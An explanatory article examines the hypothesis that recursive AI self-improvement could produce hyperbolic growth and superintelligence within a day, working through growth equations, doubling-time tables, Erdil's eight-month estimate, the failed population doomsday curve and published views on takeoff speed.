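# Hyperbolic takeoff: could self-improving AI reach superintelligence within a day?

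## The claim and the terms it uses

Hyperbolic takeoff is a hypothesis about how artificial intelligence (AI) might develop once AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. If every improvement brings the next one sooner, progress keeps speeding up, and in the simplest mathematical model the systems' ability reaches infinity on a finite date. The hypothesis is named after the shape of this growth curve, a hyperbola. In this field, "takeoff" means the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. In the most extreme version of the hypothesis, the last part of that transition takes less than a day.

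In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, he reasoned, so such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, but declined to guess on what principles. Good did not estimate how long a machine would need to design its successor or how much better the successor would be, so his argument is consistent with an explosion that lasts an afternoon or one that lasts a century.

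The process is now called recursive self-improvement. AI systems do part or all of the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. The word "self" is used loosely. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord applies the term to a system that edits its own files and to one that builds a separate successor. He also includes cases where humans still do almost all the work or where the gains soon peter out. In this broad sense the process has begun, because AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) by Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The same systems still fail at some research tasks that experienced people can complete.

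### The argument, step by step

1. AI research is intellectual work. People come up with ideas, write code, run experiments on computers and interpret the results.
2. AI that is good enough at intellectual work can do AI research.
3. That research produces better AI, as human research does now.
4. The better AI does research faster, does more of it at once, or has better ideas.
5. The next improvement therefore takes less time than the last one did, and the one after that takes less time again.

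The last step of the argument is weak because faster researchers do not guarantee faster progress. The remaining problems may be harder than the ones already solved. The philosopher David Chalmers called the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky treated the size of the return on added intelligence as an open question and sketched three possible answers.

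In what Yudkowsky called an "intelligence fizzle", ability rises only with the logarithm of the work that goes into it. An AI that spends *w* units of work on itself gains log(*w*), and when it reinvests the gain it reaches log(*w* + log(*w*)), which is hardly any higher. With *w* at a million, the first return is about 13.8 and reinvestment adds roughly 0.00001. In an "intelligence combustion", AI joins a world economy that has grown at a roughly steady percentage for decades, no single system contributes more than a small part of the total, and growth shifts gradually to a faster rate. An AI pulls sharply ahead only in an "intelligence explosion", because it can reinvest its gains in a larger or faster mind and in better low-level algorithms, which humans have never been able to do with their own brains. Yudkowsky's evidence for the explosive case came from human evolution, where substantial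 gains in cognition did not require exponentially more selection. He conceded that this summary of the evolutionary record was heavily oversimplified, and it is far from establishing a growth rate for software.

He also used the first nuclear reactor to show how a feedback loop behaves, while warning that he did not mean it as an argument by analogy. In Chicago in December 1942, each round of fission produced 1.0006 times as many neutrons as the round before, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. If the prompt neutrons, those released immediately, had given the same multiplication on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, some 1,200 times as fast. The pace therefore depends on the length of each round as well as the gain per round, and Good's argument specifies neither. For AI, the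 length of a round is the generation time, which is the time it takes to go from one AI system to the improved system it helps build.

### Why better software acts like more researchers

A modern AI system is built around a model, a program with a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers train the model by running it on enormous amounts of data and adjusting the numbers to improve its outputs. This takes months for the largest models. Afterwards, developers can copy the numbers onto as many chips as they own and run the copies side by side, each on its own task. Compute is the amount of calculation available for training, running and experimenting with AI.

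Software efficiency is how much AI work a fixed amount of compute yields. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses "software" to mean every source of AI progress except additional compute. This includes algorithms, training data, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), the programs that surround a model and direct its work, and methods that let a model reason at length before it answers.

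Software efficiency has risen quickly even with humans doing the research. The standard example is AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. According to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), the computation needed to train a system to AlexNet's level has since fallen about threefold a year. The report multiplies this by a 1.5-fold annual improvement in chips per dollar and a 2.5-fold annual rise in spending on chips, which gives 11.25, and rounds down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". Software is included because a developer with last year's chips and this year's software can do about as much as one with more chips and last year's software.

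If AI systems are the researchers, an improvement that halves the computation each one needs lets the same chips run twice as many of them. The careers charity 80,000 Hours gives a larger example in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. If there are 10 million digital workers, and three years of progress, with efficiency tripling each year, happen within one year, the same chips can then run 270 million. Work by Chan and colleagues makes the starting number more plausible. They estimate that once AI does expert-level research at about today's running costs, a single leading developer's present compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies now employ.

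The fastest versions of the hypothesis rest on software because a company can put a better program to work almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. A software intelligence explosion means that AI progress accelerates through better software alone, while the number of chips stays fixed. Whether one could happen depends largely on a question posed by 80,000 Hours: if research effort doubles and the number of chips does not change, does the quality of the algorithms at least double? If it does, the digital workforce doubles and can then produce the next doubling.

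A rise in software efficiency means more AI labour from the same chips, but not necessarily more intelligent AI, so even very rapid growth in efficiency would not establish that AI had become superintelligent. Ord calls such growth a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work at every stage on making their successors smarter. But he also cautions that even with unlimited compute, current methods might not produce a system that excels at tasks where nobody has a clear way to score an answer.

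### Where a takeoff starts and ends

The length of a takeoff depends on what counts as its beginning and end, and definitions of these vary a good deal. Genewein and colleagues give unusually concrete ones. Their starting point is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They note that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many things, since existing systems are.

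They define a superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every domain of human activity. As a benchmark, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. A superintelligence reliably outdoes that group in a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology so that they can't build a superintelligence and give it the problem. A system that is superhuman in only one field, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, does not qualify, and a system that only matches human experts in every field falls somewhere between the two markers.

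This is a high bar. 80,000 Hours use a lower one, AI more capable than humans at basically every cognitive task, which a single tireless expert in every subject might meet. Someone who says "superintelligence within a day" could mean that AI will go from the level of the best human researcher to slightly above it, which would be remarkable, or from the level of the median person to outperforming an entire research field, which is a much larger claim.

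### Three claims that need separate evidence

The strong version of hyperbolic takeoff bundles together three claims.

One claim is that doubling times shrink towards zero. The doubling time is how long a quantity, here software efficiency or another measure of ability, takes to double at its current pace. The claim describes the shape of a curve and includes no dates.

Another claim is that the last stretch to superintelligence could take less than a day. This claim is about duration, so it depends on the starting pace and the level of ability that counts as superintelligence, as well as the shape of the curve. Suppose the first doubling of ability takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. All the doublings together then fit into two years. After ten of them, ability has grown about a thousandfold and only some 17 hours remain. If superintelligence requires far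 more than a thousandfold gain, the rest of the climb to it happens within those hours. If it requires only an eightfold gain, the same curve reaches it after three doublings, three months before the two years are up.

Few people who work on these models expect a takeoff within a day. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean years of progress compressed into months or less. Even with a hyperbolic model, Ege Erdil got about eight months from AGI to the point where the curve becomes infinite, in *Hyperbolic takeoff*, an essay for a contest on AI progress run by the forecasting site Metaculus. 80,000 Hours report that few people now find an overnight takeoff plausible, because experiments and training runs take time.

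The remaining claim, that nobody could measure the final gains, concerns the observers as much as the AI. A test that takes a week is of little use if the system becomes obsolete before the test ends, and a test that every system passes cannot rank them. The measurement claim does not depend on the one-day claim, because these problems could arise in a takeoff that lasts a year, and automated tests might conceivably keep up with a very short one.

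### Speeding up is not the same as reaching infinity

Evidence that AI progress is accelerating does not by itself show that growth is hyperbolic, though people often treat it that way. Growth is exponential when the percentage rate stays constant, and super-exponential when the rate keeps rising. Hyperbolic growth is a special case of super-exponential growth in which the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Popular writing uses "singularity" for almost any rapid takeoff, including ones with no such date.

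Ord gives a simple example of the difference. Suppose some measure of AI ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on. This growth is super-exponential. By his formula for the pattern, the measure rises about 1,300-fold in the first year and about three-trillion-fold over two, but it is still finite on every date. Its doubling time also shrinks towards zero, but slowly. It is about seven months at the end of the first month and 18 days after a year, and it falls below a day only after more than 17 years. By then the measure would have passed anything a physical quantity could reach.

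This differs from the example with halving doubling times in how quickly the intervals shrink. When each doubling takes half as long as the last, infinitely many of them fit into two years. Even if each takes only 10% less time than the last, they all fit into ten years. But if the second doubling takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter as long and so on, the total time grows without limit, and the quantity never reaches infinity. The doubling times in the 10%, 20%, 30% example shrink even more slowly. Ord argues that real feedback loops must meet a stricter condition, because the generation time must itself fall towards zero quickly enough. If every round takes at least an hour, for example, only a finite number of rounds can fit before any given date, however much each one achieves. Three months of rising growth rates in a laboratory's figures would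 fit a hyperbola, but they would fit many curves that never reach infinity equally well.

The hypothesis also doesn't require anything real to become infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects that, and Genewein and colleagues observe that in finite systems frictions usually slow growth long before the singularity, bending the curve into an S. Proponents need only claim that a hyperbola describes some substantial part of the climb better than an exponential does. The date on which the formula reaches infinity is then an upper limit on how long it can hold, and doesn't show how far AI will have progressed when some other constraint takes over.

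## How doubling times can shrink towards zero

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985) worked out what would happen if AI joined the research that makes computing cheaper. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* simplifies his idea. Suppose that computing speed takes two years to double, and that AI researchers, who run on the computers they are improving, do all the work. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, because each new term covers half the remaining distance to four.

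Solomonoff's own equations are less drastic. Human computer scientists keep working, AI researchers join them, and the price of computing initially halves every four years. The size of the research community, c, is 1 with humans alone, and the computing power that a dollar buys, x, also starts at 1. A fixed yearly budget R pays for AI researchers, so c rises at the rate R·x. The percentage growth of x is proportional to c, because more researchers make faster progress. Once the AI researchers match the human ones, c reaches 2 and the price of computing halves every two years.

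Together, these two rules make a large community grow at a rate roughly proportional to the square of its size, and it reaches infinite size in a finite time whatever the budget. If a year's budget at the starting price buys as much research capacity as all the humans have, this takes about four and a half years. It takes about 11 years with a tenth of that budget and about 21 and a half with a hundredth. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long because the feedback supplies most of the growth.

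### The general equation

Modellers usually work with a more general equation:

dA/dt = k·A^p

Here A is the growing quantity, such as software efficiency, and dA/dt is its rate of increase at time t. The constant k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent p determines how strongly the current level of A affects its growth. When A doubles, its rate of increase is multiplied by 2^p. In the four-year example, p is 2. Doubling the researchers' speed doubles the percentage growth rate, and because A has also doubled, its absolute rate of increase quadruples.

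To solve the equation for p above 1, write e for p − 1. (This e is just the excess over 1, not the number 2.718.) Move everything involving A to one side and add up both sides from the start, when A equals A0, to time t. The result is

1/A0^e − 1/A^e = e·k·t

However large A becomes, the left side can never exceed 1/A0^e. The right side keeps rising with time, so it reaches that value at a finite date, t*, and A has to be infinite by then:

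t* = 1/(e·k·A0^e)

Solving for A gives the whole curve:

A(t) = A0·(1 − t/t*)^(−1/e)

The fraction t/t* is the share of the time to infinity that has passed. As it approaches 1, the bracket approaches zero, and a negative power of a number close to zero is very large.

The term k·A0^e is the percentage growth rate at the start, so the time left to infinity, then and at every later moment, is 1/(e × the current growth rate). Each doubling takes 2^(−e) times as long as the one before.

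| Growth exponent p | Solution | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Reaches infinity at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A0 + kt (a straight line) | Twice as long | No |
| ½ | (√A0 + kt/2)² | About 1.4 times as long | No |
| 1 | A0·exp(kt) (exponential) | The same | No |
| 1½ | A0/(1 − t/t*)² | About 0.7 times as long | Yes |
| 2 | A0/(1 − t/t*) | Half as long | Yes |

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, give an example that they say is an illustration, not a forecast. They start from a growth rate of about 15.4% a month with continuous compounding, which would double A every 4.5 months if it stayed constant. They set e at 0.39, the value implied by the central estimates of Chan and colleagues. The time to infinity is then 1/(0.39 × 0.154), or 16.65 months. The first doubling takes 3.94 months rather than 4.5 because growth speeds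 up during it, and each later doubling takes about 24% less time than the last.

They would make a fragile forecast in any case. With the same starting growth rate, the infinity is more than five years away if e is 0.1 and 54 years away if e is 0.01. Li and colleagues prove, for a version of the model in which improvements arrive at random, that the average waiting time is infinite if all anyone knows about p is that it is above 1, possibly only slightly. In that version, t* also becomes a spread of possible dates, and the uncertainty about the time left, as a proportion of that time, does not shrink as the explosion gets closer.

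The exponent p affects the shape of the curve as well as when it reaches infinity. If several curves reach infinity on the same day, then halfway to that day A has risen about a thousandfold if p is 1.1, doubled if p is 2, and risen by only 41% if p is 3. A higher exponent therefore leaves more of the growth until the end. It is easy to assume the opposite, because a higher exponent also makes the curve reach infinity sooner when the starting growth rate is the same.

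### What the exponent stands for in AI research

For AI, p is usually derived from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, and Ord sets out the steps. In Jones's model, technology A improves at a rate proportional to L^λ·A^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, and is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. With a fixed number of researchers and β above zero, A grows more slowly than an exponential, so it doesn't explode.

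But if AI does the research, the number of researchers is no longer fixed. It equals the compute devoted to research multiplied by software efficiency. Replacing L with that product and holding compute constant gives the general equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic when λ is larger than β, that is, when the gain from extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of the problems.

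The ratio λ/β is the returns to software research, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. p is therefore above 1 exactly when r is above 1, though p and r are different numbers. Chan and colleagues' central estimates are about 1.39 for r and 0.39 for λ − β. Here r − 1 nearly equals λ − β only because β happens to be close to 1.

### A test that works for any growth law

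Nothing guarantees that the growth of AI follows a power of A. Suppose instead that A grows at some rate f(A), where f can be any function that stays above zero. Gaining a small amount dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and adding up all the small steps from A0 to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A0 to infinity

If the doubling times add up to a finite total, A reaches infinity after that much time; otherwise, it never does. In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time, so the total is infinite. When p is above 1, each doubling time is shorter than the last by a constant factor, so the total is finite.

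The equation dA/dt = A·log A lies between those cases. Its growth rate rises with the logarithm of A, so growth is super-exponential, but the doubling times still add up to infinity. A quantity that starts at 10 and whose number of zeros doubles every year grows this way. It is 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. After ten years it is a 1 followed by 1,024 zeros, and its doubling time has fallen below four hours. It is still finite and will be on every later date, because its doubling times shrink like the terms of 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, the slower pattern, whose total has no limit.

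Ord suggests that the logarithm could have a real cause. If each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learn a little from one another, then total progress is proportional to A·log A. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg recounts a similar argument about networks by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil said that the internet doesn't become twice as valuable to each user when the number of users doubles, so its total value might grow as n·log n. Ord concedes that in equations of this kind the gap between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow, and that duplicated work or scarcer ideas could easily push growth out of it. The gap becomes much wider once each round of improvement takes a definite length of time.

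A model can have a singularity but show little growth until just before it. If A grows at the rate exp(A), the sum of its doubling times is finite and A reaches infinity. But when only a millionth of the time remains, A has gained only 14 units. If that law failed just before the end, an observer would have seen hardly any growth, whereas the law without a singularity would have produced a number with more than a thousand digits.

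### How little speed-up is enough

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec tested how far he could weaken the feedback between knowledge and computing power before the infinity disappeared. He first assumed that every addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If computers in turn produce the knowledge, both quantities reach infinity. He thought this assumption "surely too optimistic", since new discoveries often make old ones obsolete instead of adding to them. So he let computing power rise more slowly with knowledge, and both quantities still reached infinity until he made computing power simply proportional to knowledge, which gives exponential growth. The infinity returns if computing power grows as the square of knowledge, because each computer gets faster and the number of computers also rises.

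Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that if the speed at which x grows is proportional to a power of x, x reaches infinity in finite time for every exponent between 1 and 2, though not for 1 itself. With a starting growth rate of 100% a year, this singularity is one year away for an exponent of 2, ten years away for 1.1 and a hundred years away for 1.01. When he multiplied x by a logarithm of x instead of raising it to a power, growth was extremely fast but x always stayed finite. When he squared the logarithm, x again reached infinity in finite time.

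Ord restates the result in terms of successive generations of machines, each designing the next. Suppose the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, and design time falls in proportion. The generations then take 1, ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on of the time the first one took, and together they take only about 1.64 times as long as the first. This happens even though the percentage improvement per generation falls towards zero, with the 101st generation only about 2% faster than the 100th. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, there is no singularity. The threshold is only slightly higher than that, since n·log n is slightly too slow and n·(log n)² is fast enough.

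In these models, the curve can reach infinity even if the percentage gain from each generation dwindles to almost nothing. This is because the models assume that the whole cycle speeds up with the machines, including the parts that don't involve thinking. Ord points out that in practice faster chips have required more and more labour and capital, and that manufacturers need time to put a new generation into production.

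### Human population, a hyperbola that failed

The best-known hyperbola fitted to real data concerns people. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. The three researchers, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, proposed that humans are different because they communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population is better at keeping its members alive and its growth rate rises with its size. This leads to the general equation again, and their best fit has an exponent almost exactly equal to 2:

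population = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99

The "years left" run out in late 2026, give or take five and a half years, and the paper's full title gives the day as Friday, 13 November. The date depended on population continuing to grow as it had for two thousand years. The curve typically differed from the data by about 7%. Von Foerster and colleagues also claimed that earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the population figures of their own times: Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

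As of early October 2026, the day is about five weeks away. The formula gives a current population of roughly 1.7 trillion, about 200 times the real figure.

Alexander (2019), in *1960*, dates the slowdown in growth to the 1960s, and Sandberg notes that population has not fitted the hyperbola since 1970. Total population took longer to fall behind the curve than the growth rate did. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes that world population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and its doomsday. By then the formula required growth of 3% a year, twice the rate it had required in 1960, but actual growth had been slowing. Someone who tracked only total population could have believed in the hyperbola for a quarter of a century after the process behind it had changed.

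A 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer helps to explain what changed. Sandberg summarises it in two assumptions. The first is that more people have more ideas, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. The second is that income per person stays at subsistence level, so every improvement in technology ends up feeding more people instead of making them richer. Together, these assumptions imply that the number of people added each year is proportional to the square of the population. Kremer tested the model against population estimates reaching back a million years and found that the growth rate of population had been roughly proportional to its size.

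The second assumption failed when extra output stopped turning into extra people at the old rate, which broke the feedback loop. One explanation in Sandberg's survey is that parents began to have fewer children and invest more in each. In another, population still tends to grow in proportion to its square, but a limit on how fast humans can reproduce keeps it from becoming infinite and makes growth start to fall around the year 2000. Alexander argues that the slowdown cancelled the singularity because people were also the researchers. He suggests that AI may revive it, since money could then buy researchers directly.

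Others have fitted such curves to economic output instead of headcounts. In 2020 David Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used estimates of world output over about 12,000 years to fit a model that allows for random shocks. It favoured accelerating growth, and the median date for output becoming infinite was around 2047. Sandberg reports that the economist Robin Hanson reached a different conclusion from a series covering two million years. Three exponential eras, with doubling times of about 224,000 years, 909 years and 6.3 years, fitted the data better than a hyperbola. They correspond to hunting, farming and industry, and the switch from each to the next was quick. On this reading, the growth rate has jumped twice and otherwise stayed roughly constant.

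The historical record is weak evidence that growth follows a hyperbola in particular. Figures for ancient populations and economies are rough, and two thousand years of history contain little growth to fit a curve to. On the curve of von Foerster and colleagues, world population doubled fewer than five times between the year 0 and 1958. The record does make it plausible that a feedback loop can raise growth rates for a very long time.

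### Infinity as the point where the model fails

Some economists reject growth models that contain a singularity. Sandberg quotes two who require that knowledge never become infinite in finite time, which rules out every exponent above 1. He objects that this requires a simplified model to hold forever. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain singularities, and physicists take these to mark the limits of where the theory applies, but still use it elsewhere. In his view, a growth model should be judged by how well it fits the past and present, and its infinity probably means that some factor missing from the equations will take over first. Chan and colleagues interpret the infinity in their own model the same way.

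Solomonoff also wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down. He thought the assumption most likely to fail in his own was that the price of computing would keep falling steadily, because the fall had so far depended on a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He granted that "infinity is a bit high", but still thought it very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years that his middle budget allowed.

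That forecast requires the equations to hold for all but the last 1% of the way to the infinity, because the community in his model reaches a hundred times its starting size only about six weeks before that point. Human population stopped following its curve more than half a century before the infinity that curve predicted, when it still took nearly thirty years to double.

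## What a takeoff within a day would require

"Superintelligence within a day" can mean that AI goes from human level to superintelligence in less than 24 hours. It can also mean that the process takes months or years but ends in a burst lasting less than a day. The equation from the previous section covers both cases, but they require very different real-world conditions.

Let D be the length of the next doubling. Each later doubling takes 2^(−e) times as long as the one before, where e is again p − 1, so the time left until infinity is

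D + D·2^(−e) + D·2^(−2e) + … = D/(1 − 2^(−e))

### A long climb with a short last stretch

In the earlier example, the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so p is 2. After about 9.5 doublings, A is 730 times its starting level and one day away from infinity. If p is 1.2 and the first doubling still takes a year, A reaches infinity after 7.7 years, and each doubling shortens the remaining time by only 13%. A must then double about 57 times, growing by 17 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), before only one day remains.

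| Growth exponent p | Time from start to infinity | Doublings before the last day | Growth before the last day | Length of the next doubling when one day is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 years | 4.5 | 22-fold | 18 hours |
| 2 | 2 years | 9.5 | 730-fold | 12 hours |
| 1.5 | 3.4 years | 20.6 | 1.6 million-fold | 7 hours |
| 1.39 | 4.2 years | 27.2 | 150 million-fold | 5.7 hours |
| 1.2 | 7.7 years | 57.3 | about 10^17-fold | 3.1 hours |

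All these rows start with a doubling that takes a year. The exponent of 1.39 comes from the central estimates of Chan and colleagues.

On paper, hyperbolic growth with any exponent p above 1 reaches infinity at a finite time, so most of the growth always falls in the last day. This tells us something about AI only if superintelligence lies far enough up the curve and real systems still follow the curve when they get there. With p at 2 and a first doubling of one year, the last tenfold gain before superintelligence takes less than a day if superintelligence is at least 6,600 times the starting level. With p at 1.39, it has to be nearly 400 million times the starting level.

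If software efficiency kept growing roughly threefold a year, the rate 80,000 Hours reports, a 730-fold gain would take six years, a 150-million-fold gain 17 years, and a gain of 17 orders of magnitude about 36 years. The last-day claim assumes more room for improvement when the exponent is lower.

In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and the curve reaches infinity after about 19 months. They follow it only until progress is ten times as fast as at the start, which happens after roughly 17 months and 8.5 doublings. Nearly two months then remain before infinity, and the last day begins only after another 15 doublings, a 33,000-fold gain. By then progress would be almost 600 times as fast as at the start. Chan and colleagues caution that researchers have checked equations of this kind only against growth of a few percent a year. Even the tenfold speed-up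 is therefore an extrapolation, and the last day requires a much larger one.

### The whole climb in a day

Progress can reach infinity within 24 hours only if the first doubling is as short as the last column of the table shows, which is less than 12 hours if p is 2 and about three hours if p is 1.2. On the first day of human-level AI, progress would then have to be about 270 times as fast as a doubling every 4.5 months if p is 2, and over 1,000 times as fast if p is 1.2.

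Hyperbolic growth lowers the required starting pace surprisingly little. Suppose that superintelligence needs only a thousandfold gain, or ten doublings. With ordinary exponential growth, ten doublings fit into a day if each takes 2.4 hours. With hyperbolic growth, the first doubling can take about four hours if p is 1.2, and 12 hours if p is 2. Even strongly hyperbolic growth therefore relaxes the requirement only fivefold, while the starting pace has to rise by a factor of hundreds. Whether the whole climb could fit into a day depends mainly on how fast AI research is going when the takeoff starts.

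A sudden jump in the number of researchers might speed up progress enough for a takeoff within a day. Chan and colleagues estimate at least millions of AI researchers, compared with thousands of people today, which is roughly a thousandfold increase. Suppose a company made that switch overnight. In Jones's model of research, the pace of progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power λ. With p at 1.39, the first doubling has to take less than 5.7 hours, which is about 580 times as fast as today. A thousandfold increase in researchers achieves this if λ is at least 0.92. If λ is 0.5, progress becomes only 32 times as fast and the first doubling takes more than four days.

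Chan and colleagues' central value for λ is 1.40. Applied to an overnight jump, it would give a first doubling of about 12 minutes, though they don't draw that conclusion. Their calculation starts from today's doubling time of 4.5 months, and they note that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work or find the most valuable research hard to divide up. The 12-minute figure is better evidence that the formula breaks down for huge, sudden increases in labour than that AI could improve so fast.

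The overnight switch is also unrealistic because companies are automating their research in stages, so some of the speed-up will come before AI reaches human level in every part of the work. A first doubling of a few hours also leaves only those hours to find, test and deploy an improvement that doubles what every chip can do. Chan and colleagues note that a single training run can currently take three months or more.

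### Erdil's estimate of eight months

Erdil's *Hyperbolic takeoff* (2022) is an early attempt to put real figures into the equation. It measures the yearly output of AI systems in money, as a share of current world output. Before AGI, humans pay for and carry out the research, so AI output grows at the rate k·I^p, where I is yearly investment in AI. Once AI can replace human researchers, AI output takes the place of I, which gives the general equation.

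He took the exponent p from economic history. If human history ran a thousand times faster, he argued, k would change but p would not, so AI and human civilisation might have the same exponent even though AI runs much faster. History also limits how large p can be. If the world economy was growing by 0.1% a year around the year 1, an exponent of 1.5 puts the singularity 2,000 years later. With a much higher exponent, it would already have happened. An exponent of 1.5 also reproduces Erdil's published results.

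To find k, he compared the growth of AI revenue with the investment behind it. He used revenue of $50 billion in 2021 and $60 billion in 2022, and investment of around $100 billion. If world output is about $100 trillion, revenue rose by 0.0001 of it and investment was 0.001 of it:

k = 0.0001/0.001^1.5 ≈ 3.2 per year

He then supposed that AGI arrived immediately and that the world devoted its entire output to improving it, so that A0 equals 1:

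t* = 1/(0.5 × 3.2) ≈ 0.63 years

In Erdil's model, world output would reach infinity in about eight months, doubling for the first time after roughly 70 days. Erdil regarded this as moderately strong evidence against the fastest takeoffs, at least if AGI comes soon. The time to infinity is inversely proportional to the square root of the starting resources, so cutting it to one day would require AGI to begin with more than 50,000 times the world's present output.

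Erdil doubted that the world could spend everything on AI, because buying on that scale would drive up the price of whatever AI needed. He thought 10% to 20% of world output was a more realistic maximum. With that limit, the eight-month takeoff would apply if AGI arrived after two or three more doublings of the economy, perhaps between 2060 and 2080. When he replaced the single figures with ranges, the median takeoff lasted three months, and the middle half of the results ran from one month to one year. With Metaculus forecasts for the arrival of AGI, the median was a year and the range was four months to three years. In this model, takeoff is faster if AGI arrives later, because the economy is larger by then.

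Erdil had suggested that GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, cost between $100 million and $1 billion to create. He assumed that a model's full cost is 10 to 100 times that of its final training run. A commenter objected that the true total was probably about $20 million. He argued that two or three would be a more reasonable multiplier, because developers had learned to try out ideas on tiny models before one large run. He also said that AI models were already earning substantially more than they cost. Erdil admitted that he should have consulted the commenter beforehand, but thought $20 million was too little to pay for the researchers' time.

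This dispute doesn't change the eight-month estimate, because Erdil calculated k from total investment in AI, not from the cost of GPT-3. But the estimate depends heavily on what counts as investment. If $10 billion had produced the same rise in revenue, k would be 32 times as large and the takeoff would last about a week. Erdil put spending on training large models in 2021 at $1 billion to $10 billion. At $1 billion, the takeoff would last less than six hours, but this would be a poor estimate because it attributes the revenue growth of the entire AI software industry to spending on a few large models. Still, changing this one uncertain input can shorten the takeoff from eight months to under a day, so the eight-month estimate is weak evidence for or against a takeoff within a day.

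Another commenter brought up Amdahl's law, under which the steps a program must run one after another limit how much extra processors can speed it up. Erdil replied that AI developers had often got around this limit by adopting designs that are easier to run in parallel. He added that his estimate already seemed to reflect some serious obstacles, since it made AI only one or two orders of magnitude faster than human civilisation.

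He was more confident in a gradual version, in which the exponent rises from below 1 to above 1 as AI takes over more tasks. In most simulations of this version, AGI came a year or two before the singularity. He gave a 95% chance that AGI would have a big effect on economic growth years before the singularity, and a 75% chance that world output would double over eight years before it doubled over two years.

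### How long people expect takeoff to last

The best-known classification that includes a one-day takeoff comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, he divides the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence into three categories: slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years), and fast (minutes to days). The fast category includes a takeoff within a day, but it isn't a prediction that one will happen.

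Some readers took Bostrom to be making a stronger claim. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* attributes to him the view that AI could go from clearly below human level to obviously above it in days or hours, and calls this absurd because scientific and engineering projects don't work that fast. It allows that a computer simulation of a human mind, run at many times normal speed, might change this somewhat, but notes that Bostrom expected machine intelligence to come first. The objection is based on how fast human researchers have worked, so it is weaker against AI that thinks much faster than people, though it remains strong for any step that takes a fixed amount of time. A review of the book on the website Fourmilab mentions an even shorter period, "seconds to hours", but only as a possibility.

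Yudkowsky is the writer most closely associated with sudden takeoffs, which he nicknamed "foom". He said early on that by "fast" he meant weeks or hours, not years or decades. The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his expectation as anything from a few hours to a few years, depending on the starting point. This range fits a long process with a short final stage better than a takeoff that happens entirely within a day. His critics often present only the short end of the range. For example, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* defines foom as AI going from the ability of one human to that of human civilisation in days or hours.

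In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes remembers the typical takeoff scenario as lasting "days, weeks, maybe months", with a small team building the system on very little compute. He still finds this much more plausible than most of his colleagues do. One commenter on his essay put the chance at perhaps 3% that a small team with fewer than 32 high-end AI chips would take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group had built powerful AI. The estimate is low because of doubts about the small team and its few chips as well as the speed.

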